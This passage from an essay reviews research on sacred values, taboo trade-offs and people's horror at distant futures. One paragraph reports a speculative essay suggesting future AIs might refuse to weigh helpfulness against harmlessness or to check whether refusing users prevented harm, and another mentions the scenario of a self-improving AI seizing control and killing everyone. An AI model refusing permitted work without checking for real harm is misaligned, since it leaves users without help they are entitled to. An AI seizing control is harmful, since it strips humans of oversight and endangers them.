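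Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that the idea of a sacred value having infinite worth is coherent. Anyone who put infinite worth on forests would have to give up everything else for the smallest chance of saving one. A rule against destroying forests is much easier to follow, because a person can obey it by doing nothing.

Obeying the rule may not save the forest, however, because a person who refuses to fell any tree will not cut a firebreak. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine opening a dam, which would save 20 species of fish but wipe out some other species downstream. Across eight dilemmas like this one, people with more protected values tended to accept fewer losses to prevent greater ones. Tanner and Medin found the opposite in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (2004), where people with strong protected values were more inclined to act and felt obliged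 to. So holding something sacred may lead some people to act to protect it and others only to avoid harming it themselves.

### Anger at the question

According to Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs*, people find it offensive to be asked to put a price on their children or their loyalty to their country. A taboo trade-off is an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) predicted that people would condemn anyone who even considered such a trade-off, and would condemn them more the longer they thought about it.

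They gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital director, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver. In some versions, Robert could save Johnny or spend the $1 million on equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In others, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off, because both sides of it are sacred. The story also varied whether Robert decided quickly and easily or only after long thought. Participants' outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged:

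| What Robert chose | Quick decision | Slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's other needs over Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Johnny over the hospital's other needs | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.3 | 3.3 |

When Robert took a long time to choose saving Johnny over keeping the money, outrage was more than twice as high as when he chose at once. But when he had to choose between two children, people thought better of him for taking a long time.

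Merely reading about a taboo trade-off seems to make people want to reaffirm the value. Participants who read about the choice involving money were more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than those who read about the choice between two boys (4.9 against 4.1 on a 7-point scale). Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, but they admit that participants may instead have concluded from the story that hospitals needed more organs.

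What counts as taboo depends on the community. In another experiment, students from campus political groups judged nine exchanges, including the sale of votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while the 12 libertarians hardly minded. The libertarians' written comments suggested that they were angry only at people who wanted to ban such deals.

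### Payments that made peace deals less acceptable

Most of these participants were students reading about strangers. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested people who stood to lose something they held sacred, in surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

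All the participants opposed compromise on the issues at stake. Some said they would refuse any compromise, however great the benefit to their people. These "moral absolutists", as the researchers called them, made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and roughly four-fifths of the refugees.

In each experiment, a third of the participants, chosen at random, read a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful compromise. Another third read the same deal with an added benefit, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession by the other side. The table gives one deal for each group.

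| Group | Deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their sacred right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
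| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The concessions added little practical value. For instance, the settlers' deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so a Palestinian promise not to return made no material difference.

Participants who weren't absolutists opposed the deal less when it came with a benefit, as an economist would expect. Adding the benefit made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. In one of the settlers' deals and one of the refugees' deals, the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity rather than money, which makes it harder to explain their reaction as anger at a bribe.

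Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among absolutist settlers, they cut the odds of strong support for a violent response by three-quarters, enough to lower such support from, say, 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. Among the students, they roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. The concessions did not make participants more confident that the deal would work, so people were responding to the gesture itself.

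The participants answered hypothetical questions, and only about 90 absolutist settlers read each version of a deal. The participants also sorted themselves into absolutists and others, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they distrusted the people making the offer.

The anthropologist Scott Atran, who co-wrote the study, later said that the backfire effect also appeared among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes him as saying that it arises even for values that had no religious meaning at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. Morteza Dehghani, Atran and colleagues reported in 2010 that only a small minority of Iranians held the nuclear programme sacred. These results extend the finding to new places but don't check it independently, because the same researchers worked on the studies.

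### Exceptions people find for themselves

After seven small experiments, Baron and Leshner reached a very different conclusion and called protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". People evidently give absolute answers quite easily. When Baron and Leshner began by asking 50 students about 13 actions, on average 57 per cent said that an action was never acceptable, however great the benefits. The figure was 88 per cent for supplying water through pipes containing lead and 64 per cent for removing dying patients' organs without consent.

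Some of these answers changed when people thought about them. In a later experiment, participants tried to imagine a benefit that would justify each of several actions, such as wiping out a species of fish. Among those who did this for half of the actions, absolute refusals fell from 48 to 34 per cent for that half. Refusals barely changed for the other actions, so the exercise did not make people more willing to trade in general.

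Baron and Leshner also tested conflicts between sacred values. Participants imagined being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. Even when they regarded both programmes as protected, in two-thirds of cases they didn't think it immoral to cut either. In about a quarter of cases, they said such choices could always be avoided, twice as often as for ordinary values. People can comfortably hold several absolute values if they don't expect those values to conflict.

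A low probability of harm also helps people avoid the conflict. In one experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically modified wheat that might kill some of those who ate it or drive wild species to extinction. Some said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, and others said they would reject it even then. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, these two groups approved it 43 per cent of the time. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they approved it about 8 per cent of the time. An absolute value would rule out both risks, but people may treat a very small chance as zero.

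A sacred value can give way through many small risks, without anyone making a forbidden trade or noticing when it happened. Suppose a society would never knowingly trade a species for money, but accepts a 1 in 10 million chance of losing one each time it approves a new product. After 10 million approvals, there is a 63 per cent chance that it has lost at least one species.

These results are hard to reconcile with those from the peace deals, because both teams identified absolutists with almost the same question. Ginges and colleagues were partly answering researchers who thought that such values were only "pseudosacred". But Baron and Leshner's participants tried to think of exceptions themselves, while the settlers and refugees heard that someone else would reward them for giving in. The stakes also differed, since few people center their lives on opposing lead pipes. Researchers could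 test which difference explains the results by asking settlers to think of their own exceptions.

### Describing the trade differently

Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people who reject a taboo trade-off often accept it when someone describes it as a routine or tragic one. In the hospital story, Robert could easily do this by pointing out that better equipment and better doctors also save lives. The same choice about the money and the liver would then be a tragic trade-off between Johnny's life and the lives of other patients.

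This may be an honest description, since nearly all hospital spending affects someone's chance of survival. It can also be an excuse, since a company that wants to drill in a nature reserve will talk about jobs and families whatever its reasons. Rewording also has limits, as Tanner and Medin found that describing the same outcomes positively or negatively affected other people but not those with strong protected values. A new description probably has to bring in something else that people hold sacred.

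In the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, people on both sides have said that a symbolic concession, with no land given up, could make talks possible. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy of 1948, the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

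People can also change a sacred rule by redefining what breaks it. Biblical law requires lenders to cancel debts every seventh year. According to Jewish tradition, the sage Hillel saw in the first century BCE that people had stopped lending to the poor as that year approached, so he introduced the *prozbul*, a document that transferred debts to a court. The rule covered only private lenders, so the court could collect the debts for them while the commandment stayed fully in force. Hillel's supporters could say that he had served the law's purpose of helping the poor.

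### Life insurance in the United States

The sociologist Viviana Zelizer described a slower change of this kind in *Morals and Markets* (1979). By the early nineteenth century, Americans were insuring ships and buildings, but few insured their lives. Critics said life insurance turned death into a source of profit and put a price on human life. Some religious people thought a man who bought it was refusing to trust God to look after his family. Others feared that buying a policy would make them die sooner, and some widows saw the payout as blood money.

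Life insurance sales took off in the 1840s, and the amount Americans held grew from less than $5 million in 1840 to about $2 billion by 1870. Insurers had enlisted ministers and presented a policy as a father's last act of care, one that would provide for his children after his death. The preacher Henry Ward Beecher declared that people had stopped asking whether a Christian might insure his life and now asked whether he could justify not doing so.

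Economic changes also explain part of this growth. More families lived in cities on one man's wages and had no farm to support them if he died. New companies sent agents from door to door, and an 1840 law in New York let a wife insure her husband's life and protected much of the payment from his creditors. Zelizer argues that economics can't be the whole explanation, because other kinds of insurance had succeeded much earlier in the same country. That comparison supports her case but doesn't settle it, because merchants had long needed to insure their ships, while wage-earning families became common only later. The sermons may also have followed the demand as much as they created it.

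Hardly anyone who bought life insurance concluded that a life has a price. Buyers saw the money as support for a family, not payment for a husband, although money can still seem an insulting substitute for something sacred. Buyers in 1870 could therefore say that they honoured life and family as much as their grandparents had. A critic from 1820 might have answered that they no longer held the value, even though they still used its language.

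### Seeing the sacred from a distance

Hanson (2023), in *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same*, offers a theory that might explain why the vocabulary lasts. He collected 68 features that people associate with sacred things and tried to explain most of them with two hypotheses. One, from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, is that sacred things bind a group together by giving its members a shared view of something. The other draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant things. For example, they tend to describe studying next year as "doing well in school" and studying today as "reading a textbook".

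People close to something see details that people further away miss, so the two may disagree about it. A patient knows how painful and uncertain her treatment is, while her healthy neighbour thinks of medicine as something that saves lives. Hanson suggests that groups avoid such disagreements by learning to see sacred things as if from far away, even up close. The patient and her neighbour can then agree that medicine is wonderful, but they will be worse at judging whether a particular treatment works.

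Hanson applies this to love in a post reprinted in Arjun Panickssery's *Our Thinking*. Most adults have plenty of experience with love, yet they struggle to say what it is or how much else they would give up for it. He thinks they don't learn from the details because they avoid looking at love closely. Not looking closely may also help people keep a lifelong commitment, since marriage will look much the same to them at 60 as it did at 25.

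The theory accounts for a lot, but Hanson built it to fit his list, so the list can't also test it. Some of the evidence doesn't obviously fit. Tetlock's participants were outraged on behalf of one named sick boy, and the settlers knew the land they refused to give up in great detail. Hanson could say that the settlers still saw the land abstractly. To check this, researchers would need to measure how abstractly people think about something separately from how sacred it is to them. For instance, they could ask settlers to describe a sacred hill and an equally familiar car park.

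*Sacred values of future AIs* (2026) extends the theory to AI systems. It suggests that if many different AIs had to coordinate, they might come to treat helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as sacred, because developers train most of them to hold these values. They might then refuse to weigh one of these values against another, or to check whether refusing users' requests had prevented any harm. The essay's main evidence is that the AI model Claude found many matches when asked to compare these values with 62 of Hanson's features. The essay describes its idea as very speculative and not a prediction.

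### Whether vagueness helps a value last

If people see sacred values from a distance, those values should tend to keep their names while their contents change. Danaher says this can happen with an abstract value such as justice.

Baron and Leshner cite an American survey, published in 1983, in which 89 per cent of people said they believed in free speech for all, whatever their views, but only 29 per cent would have let groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. They point out that the two answers may be consistent, because someone can believe in free speech without thinking that it includes airtime. The value is vague enough that people who disagree about who should appear on television can all say that they support free speech.

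One of the peace deals is closer to a direct test. It would have let refugees settle only in a new Palestinian state, not in Israel. In one version, Israel would also recognise the historic legitimacy of the right of return, though only symbolically. Absolutist refugees reacted to this version with less anger and less support for violence, although it would not have let anyone go home. The name of the value mattered to them even without its main content, but it wasn't enough to make them welcome the deal.

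Sacred institutions can also change suddenly while keeping their names. Hanson's list includes a reluctance to change sacred things except in a big crisis. Japan's emperor kept his throne after the country's defeat in 1945, but in January 1946 he publicly rejected the idea that he was divine.

Other cases count against the theory. Observant Jews have avoided pork for well over two thousand years, and that rule is precise. The medieval church's ban on usury was also fairly precise, as it forbade any charge for a loan of money. Its content changed anyway, and "usury" now usually means charging too much. Commerce and theologians who could reinterpret the rule contributed more to that change than vagueness, which came later. Family honour is as vague as any value, but in many places both the value and the term have lost much of their influence.

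These examples are a poor sample because people remember the sacred values that lasted. A fairer test would start with everything that some society held sacred in, say, 1800. One group of historians would rate how vague each value was without considering what became of it, and another would trace whether its name and content survived. If Hanson is right, vaguer values should have kept their names more often but their content less often. Someone who wanted her descendants to honour their ancestors would then have to choose between a general phrase, which her descendants might keep while ignoring the dead, and an exact ritual, which they might stop performing.

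## Why people find distant futures horrifying, and whether that is evidence

Robin Hanson, who has spent four decades among futurists and their audiences, thinks most people are vaguely hopeful about the future but quickly become very uncomfortable when someone shows them a distant one in plausible detail. He makes this claim in *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

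Hanson's example is his own book *The Age of Em* (2016), about a world whose economy runs on "ems", computer emulations of human brains. Most ems are copies of the same few hundred highly productive people. They work nearly all the time for wages that barely cover the cost of the computers they run on. An em may make a copy of itself to do a single job, and the copy ends when the job is done. Ordinary humans have retired and live on their investments. Hanson expects most ems to be glad to be alive, but that does little to comfort people who hear about them.

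All this is one speaker's impression of audiences who chose to come. Researchers could test it by giving one group a single sentence about a changed future and another group ten pages about it. Hanson also thinks people usually calm themselves by treating such futures as science fiction, which became harder once they could talk to ChatGPT.

### Fear of AI and fear of descendants

Hanson argues that much of the fear of AI is fear of any descendants who differ greatly from us. He assumes that culture can shape people in very different ways, that cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that all three will change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. At fifty times today's pace, a decade would bring as much cultural change as five centuries do now. People would then share the world with more powerful descendants whose values were as far from theirs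 as ours are from those of people in 1526.

Many people fear a single AI that rapidly improves itself, seizes control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks this differs from his own forecast in only three ways: the descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of parents, the change is implausibly fast, and one AI is less likely than a whole world to respect older people's property. He admits that the older generation might not be safe in his version either.

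One commenter on the post said that he and his friends welcome new technology in general but fear superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Another pointed out that Hanson's list of differences leaves out the death of all humans. This is a good objection, because fear of extinction is not a kind of fear of value change. A hostile army that shares our values can still kill us.

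Hanson's argument works better against people who would object to AI successors even if nobody died. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that many people fall back on this view when he questions the takeover story. Aaronson answered that Yudkowsky and his allies fear successors who care only about something trivial, such as making tiny molecular squiggles, and don't mind successors who are merely different. Lantz adds that people may fear catastrophes more than drift, just as canoeists worry about rocks just ahead and not about which distant shore they will reach. He notes that Hanson also fears a catastrophe of this kind, a world government that ends all change.

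Hanson attributes the rest of the fear to partiality, or taking one's own side. He thinks favouring one's family or region makes evolutionary sense because it spreads one's genes or ideas, but favouring one's own generation over later ones spreads neither. He thinks favouring humans over AI is a similar mistake, since AI systems could carry our ideas forward. Aaronson replied that we can't work out from evolution which kinds of partiality we ought to have. He also distinguished wanting one's group to dominate from wanting it to survive, which far more people would accept.

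### What people expect of themselves

People may recoil from changed values partly because they think their own have finished changing. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 adults, nearly all recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. They asked some participants how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. They could then compare how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30.

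In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten things, such as success, security and pleasure. They predicted less change than people ten years older reported. The gap was smaller among older participants but remained among those over 50. Another experiment suggested that underestimating change could cost people money. Participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see a concert next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

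Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers relied on memories of change and needed measurements of it. They had checked against measurements for personality, but not for values. A separate survey had supplied the measurements by testing 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the two tests agreed at 0.52. People's memories of change gave almost the same figure, 0.51, while their predictions gave 0.65. However, random errors in tests taken years apart look like change. Someone who describes her present and future self in one sitting probably makes many of the same errors twice, so the check may exaggerate the illusion.

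The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, which Berreby reported. Suppose each of a woman's five favourite things has a 30 per cent chance of changing. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, yet there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will change. She can therefore predict no change for each of the five without believing that she will stay as she is. This is a serious objection to the study that asked about favourite foods, hobbies and best friends. But the same gap appeared in a follow-up that the objection doesn't affect, in which 1,163 people said how much they had changed, or would change, as a person.

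A later dispute concerned life satisfaction, which researchers had measured repeatedly, although it isn't a value. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, concluded that most people either predicted correctly or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that this analysis had compared averages, which can hide individual changes, just as the average height of all the lifts in a skyscraper hardly changes while each lift keeps moving. When they measured each person's change separately, they found that 3,909 people had, on average, underestimated it. The problem of random error applies here too.

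Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, found that a representative sample of 887 Americans thought personality changed less over a lifetime than nearly all the other characteristics they rated, such as health and income. But in eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people, personality changed about as much as those characteristics, and often more. This supports the idea that people overestimate how settled they are. For values, though, the main evidence is still one large study that relies on memory. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports that the changes people recall and expect vary between cultures, so French television viewers may not be typical.

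### What people expect of everyone else

People also tend to think that others will come to agree with them. *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (Rogers, Moore and Norton, 2017) reports six studies of this tendency, covering political views, scientific beliefs and tastes. For instance, supporters of Donald Trump thought future people were more likely to support him than to oppose him, and his opponents expected the reverse. The tendency was stronger than people's tendency to overestimate how many others already agree with them, and it was strongest when they regarded their view as fact rather than taste.

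This fits Hanson's observation well. If someone assumes that her great-grandchildren will share her opinions, a vague future sounds pleasant until she reads a detailed description in which they hold opinions she hates. But the studies weren't about futures centuries away, and nobody has checked whether the people with the most optimistic expectations are the most shocked.

Belief in moral decline is just as widespread. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that pollsters asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said morality had declined. In 59 other countries, the figure was 86 per cent. In Mastroianni and Gilbert's own 2021 experiment, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people had been at different times.

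| Time | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before the participant's birth | 5.14 |
| The year of the participant's birth | 5.13 |
| When the participant was 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

People of all ages dated the decline to roughly the time they were born. Transparent Replications repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

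Mastroianni and Gilbert think the decline is an illusion. When pollsters asked people about present behaviour, such as whether strangers had been helpful, the answers hardly changed over the decades. The psychologists suggest that people hear more bad news than good about strangers, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones. Together, these effects would make the present look worse than it is and the past look better than it was. They would also explain why participants thought the people they knew personally had improved.

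Others dispute the statistics. Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse?* (2026) points out that the 177 American items included over 70 different questions, so changes in wording could hide a trend. When pollsters repeatedly asked how satisfied Americans were with the country's direction on morals and ethics, the answers became clearly more negative.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, Scott Alexander notes that the share of Americans who find other people trustworthy fell from about 45 to 30 per cent in 50 years. Mastroianni and Gilbert count this as negligible because the year of the survey explains only about 0.8 per cent of the variation in answers. That figure is correct but misleading, because people interviewed in the same year disagree so much that even a steady 15-point fall explains only 0.8 per cent of the variation.

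Alexander suggests that each generation correctly sees the world moving away from the morals it learned in childhood. Between 1940 and 2020, American church membership fell from 75 to 50 per cent, and the share of people who had sex before marriage rose from 20 to 75 per cent. Someone who grew up with the morals of 1940 has seen a real decline by those standards. Mastroianni and Gilbert can't rule this explanation out, because they excluded questions on which Americans' moral views differ widely, such as church attendance. But their participants rated kindness and honesty, which people valued in 1940 and still value now, so Alexander's explanation is probably incomplete.

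Neither explanation accounts for the vague hope that Hanson describes. If people just expected the decline they believe in to continue, they would dread the future before hearing any details. Perhaps they expect behaviour to get worse while opinions on the big issues move closer to their own.

### Moral traits and identity

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Strohminger and Nichols asked which changes to a mind would make someone a different person. In one of their five experiments, participants read about a man who received a partial brain transplant after an accident. He lost his memories in one version, his ability to recognise objects in another and his conscience in a third. Participants were least inclined to call him the same person when he had lost his conscience. In a later survey of 248 relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases, they found that changes in a patient's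 moral traits did more than memory loss to make the patient seem like a different person.

People's judgments also depend on whether the change is for the better or the worse. Kevin Tobia (2015) adapted the story of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his brain. People were more likely to say that Gage had become someone else if he had turned from kind to cruel than from cruel to kind. De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues (2017) found the same for an imaginary nation, which people saw as more like the same nation if it had become more equal than if it had become more discriminatory.

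If people think of a civilisation in this way, they might still see descendants with new bodies and languages as "us", but descendants with different morals would seem like strangers who had replaced us. Since people judge the new morals by their own, they will usually think the change is for the worse. Starmans and Bloom (2018) doubt that such studies are about identity. When people say that a man is "not the same person", they may only mean that he has changed a lot. Even so, the studies would show that people see moral change as particularly large.

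### All the losses at once

Any description of a distant future also leaves out the years in between. Aaronson said that people accept a change of 1 per cent in each generation, even if it eventually leads somewhere very different. At that rate, only 37 per cent of the original values would remain after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. Each generation would live through only a small part of the change, but someone who reads about the result encounters all of it at once.

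Aaronson has few interests in common with his two-year-old self, but he still identifies with that child through a chain of earlier selves, each of whom could recognise the one before. People who live through a long change have a similar chain of parents and grandparents, which someone reading about a distant future lacks. She also doesn't have whatever her descendants enjoy in place of what they have lost. If they have replaced music with an art form that needs senses she doesn't have, she will notice only that music is gone.

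Fiction has probably done little to prepare people for distant futures. Aaronson remarked that writers give even the strangest beings familiar desires and quarrels, because readers couldn't follow the story otherwise. A description of the future may also pair the loss of something sacred with a gain in wealth, and so provoke the anger people feel at taboo trade-offs.

Knowing more about a future need not make it more frightening. Hanson thinks the public rejected nuclear energy because it could picture a nuclear future in unusual detail. Mowshowitz replied that if people could see the world they would have had with plentiful nuclear power, they would realise that rejecting it was a mistake. If he is right, people fear a future most when they know enough about it to see the losses but not the benefits.

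### How much horror can prove

Horror is evidence that a future is bad only if people feel it more often about bad futures than about good ones. Most of the explanations above suggest that people would feel it about almost any future that was strange enough. Suppose that they would recoil from 99 per cent of bad distant futures and 90 per cent of good ones. If a future was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, their horror would raise the chance that it was bad from 50 to only 52 per cent. Calm would be much stronger evidence that the future was good, because it would lower the chance that it was bad from 50 to 9 per cent.

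These figures are invented, and the result depends on the difference between them. If Yudkowsky is right that small changes in values can destroy most of what matters, most strange futures are bad. But then the evidence that they are bad comes from his argument that value is fragile, and people's horror adds little to it.

People can learn more from their horror by asking which details cause it. Someone who dislikes the ems' world might find that she minds their poverty, their short-lived copies, or only that they live inside computers. If she learned that the ems were rich and that no copy ever ended, she could see how much of her horror remained.

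### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect a common error called status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are simply because they are that way. In one experiment on this bias, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap one item for the other. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had, although students who could choose freely between the two divided fairly evenly.

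The test is to ask someone who thinks increasing some quantity would be bad whether reducing it would be bad too. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present amount is best, and if she can't, she may be biased. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. People who fear the effects of raising it rarely want to lower it. Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to keep the present amount, such as that evolution may have found a good balance or that the change itself may be disruptive or risky.

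We can apply the test to some values. Suppose a father is horrified by a future in which people care as much about strangers as about their own children. He can ask whether people should favour their children even more than they do now, as many did when family came before law. If he rejects that too, he needs a reason to think that our generation has the balance right. He can also use the test to compare whole periods. Most people who dislike the values of 2500 wouldn't want to return to those of 1500. But people in 1500 presumably also preferred their own values to those of their past and future, and not every century can have the best values.

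But the test is less reliable for values than for intelligence. People can judge the results of greater intelligence by values that stay the same, but they have to judge different values by their present ones, which gives the present ones an advantage. The father could say that he loves his children exactly as much as he thinks right, because that is what it means to have his values. A believer in moral truth can't give the same answer, because it would be a coincidence if the truth matched the opinions of her own time.

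Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test has the same difficulty. They imagine a chemical in the water supply that lowers intelligence, and a permanent treatment that offsets the loss. When the chemical later disappears, people will become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would want to damage their brains to restore the old level, which suggests that the higher level is better. But if the chemical and the treatment had instead changed how much people loved their families, the people deciding whether to go back would already have the new values, so their refusal would show only that they liked being as they were.

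### Losses that nobody misses

Critics of technological fears often point to a long record of false alarms. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor traces popular predictions that technology would destroy civilisation back to the end of the First World War. In the 1930s, Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. The Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Later generations feared nuclear winter, overpopulation and pollution. Landau-Taylor says the public usually loses interest in each predicted disaster after 20 or 30 years.

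Because of this record, he demands complete arguments, but he still thinks each prediction should be examined on its merits. The record is biased, since nobody would have survived a correct prediction to write about it. Some warnings also helped prevent what they predicted. By his own account, rich countries cleaned up their air and water by requiring industry to install new equipment.

By contrast, the blogger algon33 argues in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025) that many people who predicted the loss of something they valued were right. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates warns that writing will weaken people's memories, and hardly anyone now recites epic poems by heart. Some coffee houses did breed rebellion, as their opponents had feared. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Opponents of easier divorce expected more divorces, and the American divorce rate more than doubled between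 1960 and 1980.

Some of these examples are weaker than others. The divorce rate has since fallen a long way, and algon33 gives no evidence that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read difficult works. algon33 also admits that the critics got many details wrong and missed large benefits, and thinks most of the changes were worth it, but adds that this is a modern judgement. People in the past might think our lives poorer because we seldom sing together and don't let children roam alone.

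Later people's contentment doesn't prove that their ancestors were wrong to worry. Someone who has never known a poem by heart doesn't miss knowing one. Her contentment is as predictable as her ancestors' alarm, and she would probably have been content whether the change was good or bad. This makes both the alarm and the contentment weaker evidence about whether the change was good. It also gives people who fear a particular loss a reason to say exactly what it is, because a prediction like "our descendants will have stopped singing together" can be checked, while "society will collapse" usually can't.

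Hanson has come to fear untested changes in norms and now shares some of the critics' caution. A later post on Overcoming Bias ends with the warning "Beware value change", because the harm may take a long time to appear.

### Cohen's defence of what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that some preference for the present was reasonable. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argues that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if they could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. He had owned a rubber eraser since he became a lecturer in 1963, and he didn't want to replace it with a better one. Similarly, someone who loves an old cathedral wouldn't let a developer knock it down to build a slightly finer one, because she values that particular building and not just how beautiful it is.

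Cohen was a socialist and did not extend this attitude to injustice, so his argument does not support people who wanted to keep slavery. He also accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the loss.

His view gives a direct answer to the reversal test. Someone who rejects change in both directions can say she is protecting what exists, without claiming it is the best possible. Jacob Nebel (2015) argues along these lines that status quo bias can be rational. The answer works well for a language, a ritual or a city, but less well for an abstract quantity, such as how much people favour their families, because it is hard to love a quantity the way one loves a building.

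On Cohen's view, a woman could be right to grieve over a future without her language even if that future were better overall. Her grief would be evidence that something valuable will be lost, but not that its replacement is worse. The people of that future would have an equally good reason to protect whatever had taken its place. By the same argument, Romans should have kept their temples, and later Europeans should have kept the churches that replaced them. So Cohen's view supports slowing change and saving particular things, but gives no reason to fix one generation's values for good.

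### Would ancient people come round?

Horror would count for much less as evidence if it usually wore off. Mowshowitz thinks that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian brought to the present would be shocked at first but then see a great deal of good in it. Hanson wanted him to separate growth in what people can do from change in what they care about. A visitor could enjoy modern medicine and still be disgusted by how modern people treat their parents. Mowshowitz agreed that the visitor would have mixed views of modern attitudes, but he expects that most people from the past would eventually accept most of those attitudes.

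Hanson and Mowshowitz both expect most people to be repelled at first by a view of the world a billion years from now. Mowshowitz adds that people would prefer to have that world's wealth with values closer to their own. Yet he would be mostly content with a galaxy full of people who had the values of China in 2000 BCE. Hanson asked whether this meant that strange futures were likely to be acceptable too. Mowshowitz said no, because he trusts something about how biological humans adapt that AI may not share.

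Whether people would come to accept a distant future "on reflection" depends on what counts as reflection. Aaronson suggested that Plato might find the modern world disorienting at first and ordinary after ten years. If Hanson is right that most people go along with the world around them, Plato's approval would be weak evidence, because ten years in a cruel empire might have won him over too. His approval would count as evidence only if it depended on what the society was like.

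People who have lived in two societies offer a rough test. John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. In a letter of 1753, Benjamin Franklin wrote that settlers captured young by Native Americans often ran back to their captors after their families ransomed them. Native American children who had grown up among settlers, he said, left for good once they had visited their relatives. If people simply adapted to wherever they lived, both groups should have stayed with the people who had raised or held them. Franklin was passing on what he had heard, so this is weak evidence about those two societies. Researchers could get better evidence by following migrants in both directions between two cultures to see whether each group came to prefer its new home or both came to prefer the same one.

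## Insuring values with money and contracts

Someone who expects her values to fade can try to limit the damage without first proving that the future will be worse without them. Just as homeowners insure their houses and hope never to claim, she could look for a way to insure her language, her faith or her family's rites.

The term "value insurance" for such an arrangement has no settled source. Hanson and his partners don't use it in the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, although Hanson says there that we have a limited budget of control over the future and should be careful where we spend it. The closest wording is "weird-futures insurance", suggested by a reader of Hanson's *Foom Liability*, a post about legal liability for runaway AI. The reader thought the hard part would be making sure that markets could still pay out in a weird future.

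### A contract against losing one's job

In *Robots took most jobs insurance*, Hanson sets out detailed terms for insuring a different risk, that machines will suddenly take most jobs. He suggests defining the event as a fall in labour force participation from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in under ten years, by a set date. An organiser would gather assets likely to keep their value either way, such as shares in a global index fund, and split each one into two claims. If the event happens by the date, the first claim becomes the whole share; otherwise the second does. Together the two claims are always worth one share, so the organiser takes no risk.

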